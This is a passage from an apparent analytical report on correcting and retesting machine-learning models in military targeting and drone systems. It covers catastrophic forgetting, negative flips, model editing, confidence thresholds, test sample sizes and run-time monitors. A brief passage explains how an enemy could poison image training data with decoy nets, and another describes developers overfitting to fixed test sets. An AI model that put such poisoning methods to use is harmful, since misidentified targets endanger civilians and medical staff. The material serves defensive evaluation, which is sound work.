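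## Repairing a learned model

Once developers have a confirmed error and a correctly labelled record of it, they have to correct the model. Its answers depend on its weights, the numbers that its code multiplies and adds, so there is usually no faulty line of code to rewrite. Even a small image model has about 12 million weights. If it labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, the mistake comes from the combined effect of a great many of them. The same weights help it to recognise lorries, tanks and trees, so changing them enough to correct one answer may change others.

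Developers can change the weights in three ways, or leave them alone and change something around the model:

| Repair | What developers need | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The old training set, new labelled examples, computing power | Any answer may change |
| Fine-tuning | New labelled examples, and old ones to check for losses | The model loses older abilities |
| Editing weights | Access to the weights and an exact statement of the correction | The fix fails on slightly different inputs, or damage builds up over many edits |
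| Added rule or filter | A condition that the software can check | The rule blocks some correct answers |
| Changed confidence threshold | Labelled cases for choosing the new value | More missed targets or more false alarms |
| Changed data file | A system that looks things up, and correct information | A wrong entry misleads every system that uses the file |

### Retraining, fine-tuning and forgetting

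Full retraining starts from random weights and uses the old and new examples together, so training still penalises mistakes on the old ones. But the developers need the whole original dataset, which another company or command may hold, and they end up with a different model.

Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and adjusts them in small steps to fit the new examples. It is faster and needs less data than retraining from scratch. Its best-known danger is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on old tasks after training on new ones. According to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), this happens because training can overwrite weights crucial to the earlier tasks. One family of remedies, called replay, mixes old examples or artificial substitutes into the new training data.

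How much a model forgets depends heavily on how developers run the training. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, taught an open language model with 7 billion weights to use software tools, and compared different learning rates (the size of each adjustment) and batch sizes (the number of examples behind each adjustment). The most aggressive setting gave the best score on the new task but severely damaged older abilities. A gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the older ones. A developer under pressure to fix a reported fault would have chosen the damaged model if they had judged the versions only by how well they fixed it.

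Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing the version with the largest gain on the new task among those whose loss on older tests stays within a fixed limit:

maximise the gain on the new task, subject to: loss on older tests ≤ ε

This is a sensible rule for a military system too, but ε should not apply only to an average. A model could stay within an average limit of one percentage point and still lose most of its ability to recognise one kind of vehicle.

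Researchers disagree about whether ordinary fine-tuning makes models forget old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) argues that models forget less when they train on their own outputs than when they imitate examples written by someone else. Joshi and colleagues repeated the paper's worst case of forgetting and found a setting at which ordinary fine-tuning taught the new task just as well, with essentially no loss of old abilities. If they are right, much of the forgetting is avoidable, but only for developers who have tests of the old abilities and time to try several settings.

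Other results are also fairly encouraging. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 language models before and after further training and mostly found low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, discard some of the weight changes after fine-tuning, partly according to how large each change is relative to the original weight. They report that this limits forgetting to 0.25 percent while keeping 99.67 percent accuracy on the new tasks, but they tested their own method, and did so on language tasks. Neither result rules out that a model could lose a particular ability that matters, and Harmon and colleagues warn that remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting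 another.

### Negative flips

Suppose testers run an old model and its update on the same 1,000 images. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 920, so accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 percent. Behind that rise, the update fixed 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones:

900 + 50 − 30 = 920

The 30 new errors are negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. If they are scattered over many kinds of object, the update is probably worth having. But they may all fall on one class. Suppose 40 of the images show ambulances:

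| | Images | Right before the update | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances | 40 | 36 (90%) | 6 (15%) |
| Everything else | 960 | 864 (90%) | 914 (95%) |
| All images | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 920 (92%) |

The new model is better on average but has almost stopped recognising ambulances. If it now labels them as military vehicles, each mistake could lead to an attack on medical staff and patients. Its users would have no warning, because the previous version recognised ambulances well. Testers can find this problem only if they compare the two versions image by image and class by class, using a test set with enough ambulances.

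Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon (2020) define the standard measure of this problem in image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test images, which gives 3 percent in the example. They trained the same network twice on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, changing only the random elements of training. The two models had almost identical error rates, 30.24 and 30.29 percent, but the second misclassified 6.44 percent of the test images, all of which the first had classified correctly. That is about 3,200 new errors on ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

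To reduce the flips, Yan and colleagues made the new model imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. During training, the computer normally adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. Their method, focal distillation, adds a second penalty for differences between the two models' outputs:

added penalty = sum over images of w × (distance between the old and new outputs)

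The best version set w to 1 for images that the old model got wrong and 6 for those it got right. This cut the negative flip rate to 2.35 percent, while the new model's error rate rose only slightly, to 30.47 percent. Imitating the old model equally on all images lowered the negative flip rate only to 3.90 percent. Replacing both the old and the new model with 16 networks whose outputs were averaged lowered it to 1.70 percent, but this required 187 million weights instead of 12 million, which would be hard to fit on the cheap chip of an expendable drone.

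In war, developers will often need to add a category to a model, such as a new vehicle or decoy, which is harder than retraining on identical data. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. A new category takes up some of the room between the old ones, so images near a boundary can end up on the wrong side. In one small demonstration, adding dogs to a model interfered with its recognition of cats. Adding a new armoured ambulance could interfere with recognition of an old troop carrier in the same way. The paper's method trains the new model to favour wide margins around the old categories and to imitate both the old model and a separately trained one that covers all the categories.

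| Change to the model | Source | Flips with ordinary training | Lowest rate with a single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, trained again | Yan and colleagues | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Twice as many images per category | Yan and colleagues | 3.98% | 2.85% |
| From 500 to 1,000 categories | Yan and colleagues | 8.05% | 7.07% |
| From 500 to 1,000 categories | Ricci and colleagues | 9.15% | 6.02% |
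| From 50 to 100 categories, changing only the last layer of a pretrained model | Ricci and colleagues | 7.08% | 3.26% |

The rates in the last three rows are shares of the images in the old categories. Starting from the old model's weights did not solve the problem either. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the old model to add the 500 categories, the rate was 7.96 percent, hardly better than the 8.05 percent for training from scratch.

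These experiments doubled the number of categories, so adding a single decoy should normally cause fewer flips. But they also used large sets of clear, correctly labelled photographs. The version by Ricci and colleagues with a 6.02 percent flip rate raised the error rate over all categories from 32.88 to 34.12 percent. A second version had slightly more flips, 6.09 percent, without that increase. The methods have clearly improved since 2020, but none has brought the flip rate to zero while improving the model.

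A new version of a language model can also fail on problems that the old version solved, even when its overall accuracy improves. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Qwen3 scored 7.5 points higher than Qwen2.5 on a mathematics test but failed on 180 of the 3,437 problems (5.2 percent) that Qwen2.5 had solved. A newer version of Mistral scored 1.8 points higher than an older one on the same test but failed on 248 of the 449 problems (55.2 percent) that the older one had solved.

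Sheng and Lu calculate those percentages from the answers that used to be right, whereas Yan and colleagues divide by all the cases tested. By Yan's method, the 248 lost answers would be only about 5 percent of the 5,000 problems in the mathematics test. Guessing also distorts the counts. Harmon and colleagues point out that two models answering yes-or-no questions at random would show negative flips on 25 percent of them (0.5 × 0.5), although neither had any ability to lose. A report of negative flips therefore needs to state the denominator and, for multiple-choice questions, allow for chance.

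Developers could keep the old model and send it the cases where the new one is most likely to do worse. Sheng and Lu tried this on three pairs of models, sending 10 percent of the cases to the old model. Only one pair showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old model's own mistakes cancelled out the errors it avoided. No single warning sign reliably identified the cases where the new model did worse across tasks.

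An update can also make a model easier to deceive. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which deliberately manipulating an input did not fool the old model but does fool the new one. Tests on unaltered images will not reveal this loss, because both models may classify those images correctly.

### Too few examples, and examples the enemy has chosen

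All these methods require suitable data. When a new vehicle appears at the front, developers may have only a dozen blurred frames of it, taken from one direction on one day. Peacetime data is also limited. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that military datasets are often small and sensitive, and that public sources offer little variety. One infrared dataset that researchers still use dates from 2006 and covers nine vehicles, according to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). Two of its objects, an armoured carrier and a towed gun, always appear in the same picture and often hide one another, so the study excluded both.

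Synthetic images can fill some of the gap. A simulator calculates how a 3D model of a vehicle would look to a sensor from many angles. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes simulated radar images of ten military vehicles at every half-degree of rotation and three elevation angles, for a total of 2,160 images per vehicle. The researchers took the vehicle models from the internet and note that these may differ from the real vehicles, as they might in an actual operation. If a vehicle model has the wrong fuel tank or surface material, all 2,160 images repeat the mistake, so the number of images is a poor measure of how much reliable information they contain.

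The evidence on training with AI-generated images is mixed. The 2026 work on military object detection reports that such images improve results when data is scarce, and cites earlier studies in which adding synthetic images to real ones helped. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites an experiment in which training on images from one popular generator did worse than comparable training on real photographs, even after adjustments. These findings are compatible, because adding synthetic images to real ones is different from replacing them. In either case, the repair can be tested reliably only on real images, so some of the few available have to be kept out of training.

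An enemy can also poison the training data, which means deliberately placing misleading examples in it. In war, this does not require breaking into a computer, because the enemy can influence what developers collect. Suppose an enemy army parks its new launchers under a distinctive net whenever it expects reconnaissance drones. Developers train a model on the footage, and it learns to rely on the net as much as on the launcher. The army can later remove the nets to hide its launchers, or hang them over ordinary lorries to attract attacks. Test images from the same footage would contain the same nets, so the updated model would pass its tests.

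Small datasets make this easier. Ten misleading images are 0.1 percent of a set of 10,000 but 20 percent of a set of 50, and a hurried update for a new target will rely on a set closer to the smaller size. Developers can protect themselves by recording where each image came from, using footage from several places and sensors, and testing on images whose contents someone has independently confirmed. Each precaution takes time or leaves fewer images for training. A force that collects images for only a few days to speed up an update also gives the enemy a better chance of controlling everything in the sample.

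### Editing individual weights

Model editing is meant to avoid these demands by calculating a small change to the model that corrects one answer. Researchers developed most of the methods to correct facts in language models, such as the name of somebody's husband. Success rates in early tests were around 96 percent. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied six methods to questions that a language model had previously answered wrongly and found an average success rate of 38.5 percent. The older tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it replied, which nobody can do in real use, and had ignored anything it wrote beyond the expected length.

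A single edit did little damage elsewhere, but problems arise when edits accumulate, as they would during a long war. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate in the realistic test fell to about 10 percent. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes the decline in general ability under one common method to noise that repeated edits add to the weights. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that two leading methods substantially damaged a model's mathematics and language skills when they changed thousands of facts at once, while its own method preserved nearly all of those skills after 10,000 edits.

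Some narrower uses of editing look safer. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) reports minimal loss of general knowledge and reasoning after edits that adapt a model to a user's preferences. Developers who want to rely on editing should test directly for accumulated damage. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, which applies 100 edits in three different orders without restoring the original weights and rechecks earlier edits and general performance along the way.

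Confining a repair to one behaviour is harder than confining it to one fact. Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user objects, a fault known as sycophancy. In a headquarters, this could lead a decision-support system to agree with an officer's mistaken identification. But the system should still change a wrong answer when the officer supplies evidence, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a repair needs to preserve this ability. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested a repair that removes parts of the network. In nearly every condition, it reduced helpful changes of answer as well as harmful ones, a loss that a test for sycophancy alone would have missed.

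None of this work shows that editing would be safe for an image model on a weapon. Many of the methods start from a sentence with a named subject, which a picture of a misidentified lorry doesn't come with. For now, there is much better evidence for retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair image recognition.

### Rules, thresholds and small modules

Advocates of quick fixes can reply that developers often do not need to change the model's weights. Adding a rule, a threshold or a small module beside the model leaves its other answers unchanged, so the risk of new errors should be small. This argument is strong for some faults, but each kind of narrow repair involves a trade-off.

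Suppose a model's software shows users every vehicle that the model identifies as a missile launcher with a confidence above 0.7. Of the 100 vehicles shown, 80 are launchers and 20 are lorries. If raising the threshold to 0.9 removes 24 of the launchers and 15 of the lorries, the list still has 56 launchers and the 5 lorries that the model misidentified with the most confidence. The share of wrong entries falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent, but users no longer see 30 percent of the launchers that the software used to show them.

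Raising the threshold for giving an answer can make a model withhold correct answers, but it cannot turn a correct label into a wrong one. Developers can measure in advance how many correct answers they will lose. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to models that answer questions about images. The model stays the same, but the software can replace its answer with a refusal. The researchers choose the threshold by checking how many correct answers it would suppress on images held back from training. This works well where a person can take over after a refusal. Nobody can take over on a drone that has lost its video link, so the designers have to decide beforehand whether the drone should break off the attack if the model refuses to answer.

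A rule can be more precise than a threshold. Software might reject any proposed target within 200 metres of a listed hospital, whatever the model's confidence. Testers can check such a rule line by line, and it will behave the same way every time. But it only works if the software can evaluate its condition and has correct information. A rule protecting listed schools would not have stopped the strike in Minab if the database still showed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Fixing that error would have meant correcting the database, because retraining an image model would not have changed the record.

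Changing a data file is the best option when the fault is in the stored information, as it was for the F-35 that could not identify a Russian air defence system in 2022. This works only if the system was designed from the start to keep that information in a separate file. If a model's knowledge of vehicles is entirely in its weights, there is no entry to correct. Even with a separate library, the system can confuse a newly added radar signal with a similar one already there, so results from the changed file still need to be compared with the old ones.

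Small added modules store corrections separately, leaving the original weights intact, but a correction may apply to little beyond the case that prompted it. In tests by Yang and colleagues using a lenient older procedure, one such module, GRACE, gave the corrected answer 98.3 percent of the time when the question was worded exactly as before, but only 38.3 percent of the time when it was reworded. Under realistic conditions, the score for the original wording fell to 1.2 percent, mainly because modules of this type let the model add wrong information after the right answer. With an equivalent fix, an image model might recognise a lorry in the photograph used for the correction but miss the same lorry from another angle.

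Narrow repairs therefore suit faults that developers can describe in terms the software can check, in systems where withholding an answer is acceptable. They can quickly stop a model from recommending vehicles near hospitals as targets or acting on weak evidence. They are much less useful when the system misses real targets. Lowering the confidence threshold will recover some of these but cause more false alarms, and it will not add a category the model was never trained on. To recognise a new launcher in an image and distinguish it from a new ambulance, the model needs training examples of both, and the resulting update can change its answers on every vehicle it could already recognise.

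## How much testing one update needs

Good test results for an old version of a model do not automatically carry over to a retrained one. How many new trials an update needs depends on what the testers want to know, such as whether it is reliable enough to use or only whether it is worse than the version it replaces.

### Showing that failures are rare

Suppose a commander will accept an update only if it fails in less than 1 percent of uses, and the testers allow no failures at all. The expression used earlier for clean combat records, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a version passes such a test. To leave a version at the limit only a 5 percent chance of passing, the testers need

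n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 percent the result is 298.1, so they need 299 trials. If a new version arrives every week and each starts from zero, the yearly totals are large:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials per update | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 15,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 156,000 |

Driverless cars raise the same problem, because their software also keeps changing while testers gather evidence about it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite a RAND Corporation study that took the 2013 American road death rate, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the highest acceptable rate. A driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

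Whether 299 trials is a lot depends on what each trial requires. An image model can process 299 stored pictures in seconds, but finding that many new, correctly labelled pictures every week is hard. No force could fire 299 interceptors a week to test a missile update.

A test that allows no failures will also often reject good updates. An update with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent has a 22 percent chance of passing. If testers run 628 trials and allow two failures, they get the same protection against a bad update, and the good update's chance of passing rises to 39 percent.

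Developers whose update fails the test will want to retrain it and try again. Suppose every attempt produces a version that fails exactly 1 percent of the time, and each version has a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. The risk of passing an inadequate version grows if the test cases stay the same, because developers can fit the model to them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, therefore requires an independent test dataset. This dataset must share no examples with the training data, and developers must never see it. Once developers have retrained a model on its failures in that dataset, the testers need new examples.

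As with combat records, the arithmetic works only if the trials are independent. They must also come from the conditions in which forces will use the system. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that successive decisions by the same vehicle may be linked, so independence is at best approximate. A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If 300 images come from 10 flights with 30 images each, and results within a flight have a correlation of 0.2, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

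300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

Forty-four trials without a failure rule out a failure rate of about 7 percent, not 1 percent.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Salako and Muhammad found that records of a classifier's failures that don't separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A commander may tolerate a targeting model missing a launcher far more often than labeling an ambulance as one. If testers set a separate limit of 1 percent on misidentified ambulances, they need 299 images of ambulances to check it. If only 4 percent of the test images show an ambulance, they would need about 7,500 images drawn at random, or would have to seek out ambulances deliberately.

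### Comparing the new version with the old

Testers may instead take the old version as acceptable and check that the update has not made it worse. Suppose the old version succeeds in 95 percent of cases and the testers want to detect a fall to 93 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall that is real. In the usual formula, these choices appear as the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

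n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

Each version needs about 2,200 trials, or 4,400 in all. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Detecting a drop from 95 to 94.5 percent takes about 31,000 trials per version. A programme of weekly updates could therefore lose half a percentage point with each of ten updates, ending at 90 percent, without a clear decline in any single comparison. Comparing each update with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor would reveal the cumulative decline.

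Testing both versions on the same cases usually lowers the number, because it removes the chance that one version simply got easier cases. Only the cases on which one version is right and the other wrong then affect the comparison. If *D* is their share of all cases, the testers need approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / 0.02²

All three updates in this table lower the success rate from 95 to 93 percent:

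| Cases the update breaks | Cases the update fixes | D | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 4% | about 780 |
| 4% | 2% | 6% | about 1,180 |
| 6.65% | 4.65% | 11.3% | about 2,200 |

In the last row, the two versions make unrelated errors, so testing both on the same cases saves only the work of collecting a second set. The more closely an update resembles its predecessor, the fewer test cases the comparison needs. Training methods that reduce negative flips therefore reduce the testing needed as well as preventing errors.

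They also save labelling, because testers don't need to know the right answer to compare the two versions on a case where both give the same answer. In the middle row, people would have to check only the cases where the versions disagree, about 70 of the 1,180. Checking only those cases misses errors that both versions make, so the comparison cannot replace a test of the failure rate itself.

Pairing tests of the old and new versions is easy with stored images, but harder when the system acts on its own answers. A drone steered by a different model flies a different path and sees different things. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) addressed this in simulated robot tasks by giving both versions the same starting positions. On a real test range, the wind and light will have changed by the second flight.

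### Why the trials multiply

A single failure rate doesn't show how performance differs between conditions. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, three levels of jamming and five types of target make 180 combinations. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate in each would take 299 trials per combination, or 53,820 in total, all without a failure. If testers instead spread 299 trials over the expected mix, they learn about the average, but most combinations get only one or two trials. The result also stops applying when the mix changes, as when an army moves from open fields into a city.

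Combinatorial testing, one of the methods named in the Pentagon manual, chooses test cases so that particular conditions occur together at least once. In the example, twenty well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of conditions, such as fog with heavy jamming. Testing them could reveal a fault that two conditions cause together, but could easily miss one that also requires a particular target. Testing each combination once also does not establish how often the system fails.

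With a learned model, testers cannot safely fill such gaps by inferring what happens between the points they have tested. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that such inferences tend to make learned models look more predictable than they are. Engineers know that an aircraft behaves differently near the speed of sound, so they test it there. A learned model may fail intermittently in the middle of its normal range, at points that testers usually cannot predict. The guidebook recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. In worst-case tests, software or a team of people uses each result to choose the next input, searching for failures between the originally planned test points.

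Connections to other systems multiply the combinations again. If an updated system exchanges data with five others, and each has three versions in service, it may have to work with 243 combinations of versions (3⁵). *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a proposed set of testing and evaluation practices, calls for testing updates together with older components and platforms, especially where forces are networked. Testers cannot cover all 243 combinations, so they have to concentrate on the common ones or persuade commanders to keep fewer versions in service.

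Testing each part alone takes less work but can mislead. Qin and colleagues used simulated robots that performed tasks with a chain of separate learned modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. In a two-armed peg-in-hole task, one version of a module succeeded 88 percent of the time when tested alone, and the others no more than 32 percent. Including the best version changed the success rate of the whole task by up to 52 percentage points. In a door-opening task, a better grasping module fixed a failing chain, while a much better module for the final step made no such difference. An update's effect depended on the module's place in the chain, which testing the module alone does not measure. These robots were not weapons, but a chain that detects, identifies and tracks a target has a similar structure.

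### Retesting only what changed

Programmers of conventional software rarely rerun every test after every change. They trace which parts of the program use the altered code or data, and rerun only the tests that exercise those parts. Some tools do this automatically by recording which files each test depends on. If the tracing finds every dependency, the selection is safe, meaning it leaves out no test whose result the change could affect. For Patriot, tracing would have led from the new time conversion to the range-gate calculation that used it.

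The method helps little with a retrained model, because the model's answers all depend largely on the same weights, so a tool that traced dependencies would select every test. Qin and colleagues point out that no analysis of the code can guarantee a safe selection in this case, and that testers can only measure how often a selection method lets a bad update through.

Selective retesting still works for repairs that do not change the model's weights. If developers raise a confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, only answers with a confidence between those values change, and testers can find them in stored test results without running the model again. This is a considerable advantage of the narrow repairs described earlier, provided that the rest of the system does not depend on the answers they remove.

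Researchers have developed ways to choose tests for retrained models by risk. *RiskBlend* (2026) combines several warning signs to rank test inputs, so that testers find the cases the update has broken as early as possible. This helps them reject a bad update quickly. But the top-ranked inputs are deliberately unrepresentative, so testers cannot use the results in the formulas above, and they cannot infer a failure rate if they stop halfway down the list without finding a failure.

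Qin and colleagues also tried a method that tests the new module alone and runs the full chain only when the result is close. It gave the correct verdict on 39 of 48 updates. Always testing the full chain took twice the effort and got 36 right, though a difference of three verdicts is small. Some of the mistakes may have arisen because the methods accepted a loss of up to five points, while the standard for a correct verdict counted even a tie as a failure. Even so, a method that misjudges nine of 48 updates is better suited to deciding where to test first than to approving a weapon.

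### Starting from confidence in the old version

Many users would say that a version's long clean record justifies some trust in its successor. Bayesian statistics can include this trust in the assessment. An assessor states how confident they are before the new trials, and the calculation updates that confidence with the results. Zhao and colleagues use a cautious form of this method, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them.

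In one example, an assessor is 90 percent confident before any road tests that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Given that prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human. If the developer then updates the software, how far the new version must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

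The same formula can be applied to the 1 percent limit used above. If the assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that the old version fails no more than 0.1 percent of the time, it needs 83 trials without a failure instead of 299. The table gives the further trials that the update needs:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further trials without a failure |
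|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million | 24 |
| 80% | about 170 million | 218 |

If the assessor is 80 percent confident that the update is no worse than the old version, the update needs more testing than the original did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong grounds for trusting the old version's design, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. A longer clean record for the old version can eventually increase the amount of testing required, because the better the old version looks, the more the assessment depends on the possibility that the new one is worse.

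The method therefore depends on how engineers justify the 99 percent figure. For a small correction to ordinary code, they might do so by inspecting the change. For a retrained model, the obvious evidence is a comparison of the two versions, but that takes hundreds or thousands of cases and would use up the trials the method was supposed to save. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that using data from earlier versions of a learned component to support a claim about its reliability is probably infeasible.

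Even if an update is certain to be an improvement, that does not justify treating the old version's record as the new version's. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using what is known about the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one can give results that are too optimistic. The update may have turned a very bad system, which a few tests would expose, into a moderately bad one that can pass them.

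Their figures also show that doubt about the old system limits what tests of the new one can establish. In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails on no more than one use in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 successful trials, the most cautious estimate of the new system's failure rate is 0.00104. After 10,000 it is 0.001, and no number of further successes can bring it below that. To claim a lower rate, the assessor must start with stronger evidence about the old system or assess the new one separately.

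### Keeping the safety functions fixed

Developers can also limit the damage an update can do. They put conventional code around the learned model to block dangerous outputs, test that code thoroughly once, and leave it unchanged when they retrain the model. Suppose the model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the safety code stops 98 percent of its errors. The system then fails in 0.1 percent of cases (5% × 2%), and most of the evidence for that figure seems to remain valid after an update.

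It survives only if the safety code is as good at stopping the new model's errors as it was at stopping the old one's. Zhao and colleagues, who discuss this argument for driverless cars, note that a changed model also changes the set of failures that the safety system has to handle. If an update fixes errors in 2 percent of cases and introduces different ones in another 2 percent, the model's error rate stays at 5 percent. But if the safety code stops only 80 percent of the new errors, the failure rate of the whole system becomes

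3% × 2% + 2% × 20% = 0.46%

This is more than four times the old rate, even though the model's accuracy has not changed. A fixed threshold can fail in a similar way. If the retrained model is generally more confident, a rule that blocks answers with confidence below 0.9 will let more of its mistakes through.

The argument is strongest for limits that do not depend on the model. For example, separate code that checks a drone's position will keep it inside a defined area whatever the model does, as long as the navigation works. Testers do not need to repeat all the tests of that limit after each retraining, but they still have to find out how often the drone attacks the wrong target inside the area.

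### Monitors that can overrule the model

A run-time monitor checks the model during operation and switches to a more dependable alternative, such as a simpler program or a person, when it flags an output as unreliable. The Pentagon guidebook suggests that the monitor could check whether the input resembles the training data, whether the output is within the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. If this works, the model can be less reliable than the system as a whole, and each update may need less testing.

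Testers then have to test the monitor instead. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, they must verify that it recognises unreliable outputs in real time, that the system switches to the alternative quickly enough, that the alternative can do the job, and that the combination creates no new problems. A person who has to take over may be tired or inattentive. The whole system is also harder to test than a model alone.

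The fewer errors a model makes, the more cases testers have to run to test its monitor. To show that the monitor misses less than 1 percent of the model's errors, they need a sample of 299 errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. Collecting that many takes about 6,000 cases if the model is wrong in 5 percent of them, and about 30,000 if it is wrong in 1 percent. Testers can create errors artificially, but these may be easier to catch than real ones.

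Judging a monitor's interventions is difficult too. If the monitor makes a drone break off an attack, the harmless outcome does not show that the attack would have been a mistake. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with cars that brake unnecessarily. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on the simulation they use.

An update can also make the monitor out of date. A monitor that compares each input with the training data needs a new description of that data after every retraining, and the old evidence about its performance no longer fully applies. If developers leave the monitor unchanged, it may keep rejecting the vehicle that the system was updated to recognise.

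### Matching the tests to the change

The Pentagon's manual bases the amount of testing on an assessment of risk and requires testing to keep pace with the model's development. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* allows tests of periodic updates to be narrower or shallower than those done before a system first enters service. It also calls for new tests before a system moves to a different operating environment, even if its software has not changed. A correction to a map label should not have to go through the same trials as a new targeting model, because the delay would leave units using the wrong label for longer.

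Basing the amount of testing on the size of an update assumes that someone can tell a small change from a large one before testing it. For a learned model, the amount of new data or the number of altered weights is a poor guide, since Yan and colleagues found thousands of new errors after retraining a network on identical data. Qin and colleagues measured how differently old and new modules behaved on recorded data, but this did not identify the module that determined whether the robot's task succeeded. People may also feel pressure to call an urgent change small. The consequences of a mistake are easier to judge than the size of the change, so they should matter more in deciding how much to test. An update to software that sorts maintenance requests needs less testing than a similar update to software that proposes targets.

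Some systems have no settled test procedure that could be scaled down for an update. The Department of Defense's manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It focuses on models trained with labelled examples, for which testing methods are most mature.

Testers could decide whether an update needs full testing by measuring how much it changes the system's output, which would be harder to dispute than a developer's description of the change. They could run the old and new versions on a large fixed collection of recordings, count how often the two disagree, and require full testing if the share exceeds a limit set in advance. The recordings would not need labels, and a computer could do the comparison overnight. Units would still need separate tests for any new place, season or target, because old recordings contain few examples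 of the conditions that made the update necessary.

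## Simulators, test ranges and staff for repeated testing

A force that updates a model every week may need about 300 new trials each time. To run them, it needs adequate simulators and test ranges, and enough people to plan and judge the tests. The most detailed public evidence comes from the United States, where the Pentagon's testers publish accounts of what they lack.

### What each kind of test can show

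In a simulation, a computer calculates everything around the software under test, including the terrain, the weather, the enemy's radar and the movement of the drone the software controls. This lets testers try situations that are rare, dangerous or secret. The results are reliable only to the extent that the calculations match the real world.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers use a laboratory rig to feed simulated signals to the actual computer that the system will carry. This can reveal that an updated model runs too slowly on a drone's cheap chip, which a simulation on a powerful office machine would miss. Because the signals are artificial, the rig cannot show how well the model works with a dirty lens or in real fog.

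On a live range, real equipment flies or drives outdoors, and testers see effects that nobody thought to simulate. Cost, secrecy, safety rules and available space limit what they can try. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether weapons would work in combat. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the newest weapons outrange the airspace available for testing them, and the ranges need more radars and jammers that behave like an enemy's.

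*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, describes two stages of testing. Developmental tests come first and check whether a system is safe to fly and meets its specifications. Operational tests then check whether typical users can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close to combat as possible. A system that fails operational tests goes back to developmental testing. The National Academies concluded that this sequence, which had served the Air Force well for 70 years, does not work for AI.

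Only simulation can keep up with frequent updates. Most operational test missions for the F-35 fighter need eight aircraft, so 299 such missions would require 2,392 flights. At ten missions a week, a range would need 30 weeks to complete them, and a team releasing weekly updates would produce 30 more versions in that time. If one simulated trial takes an hour, 100 computers can run 299 trials in three hours.

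### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

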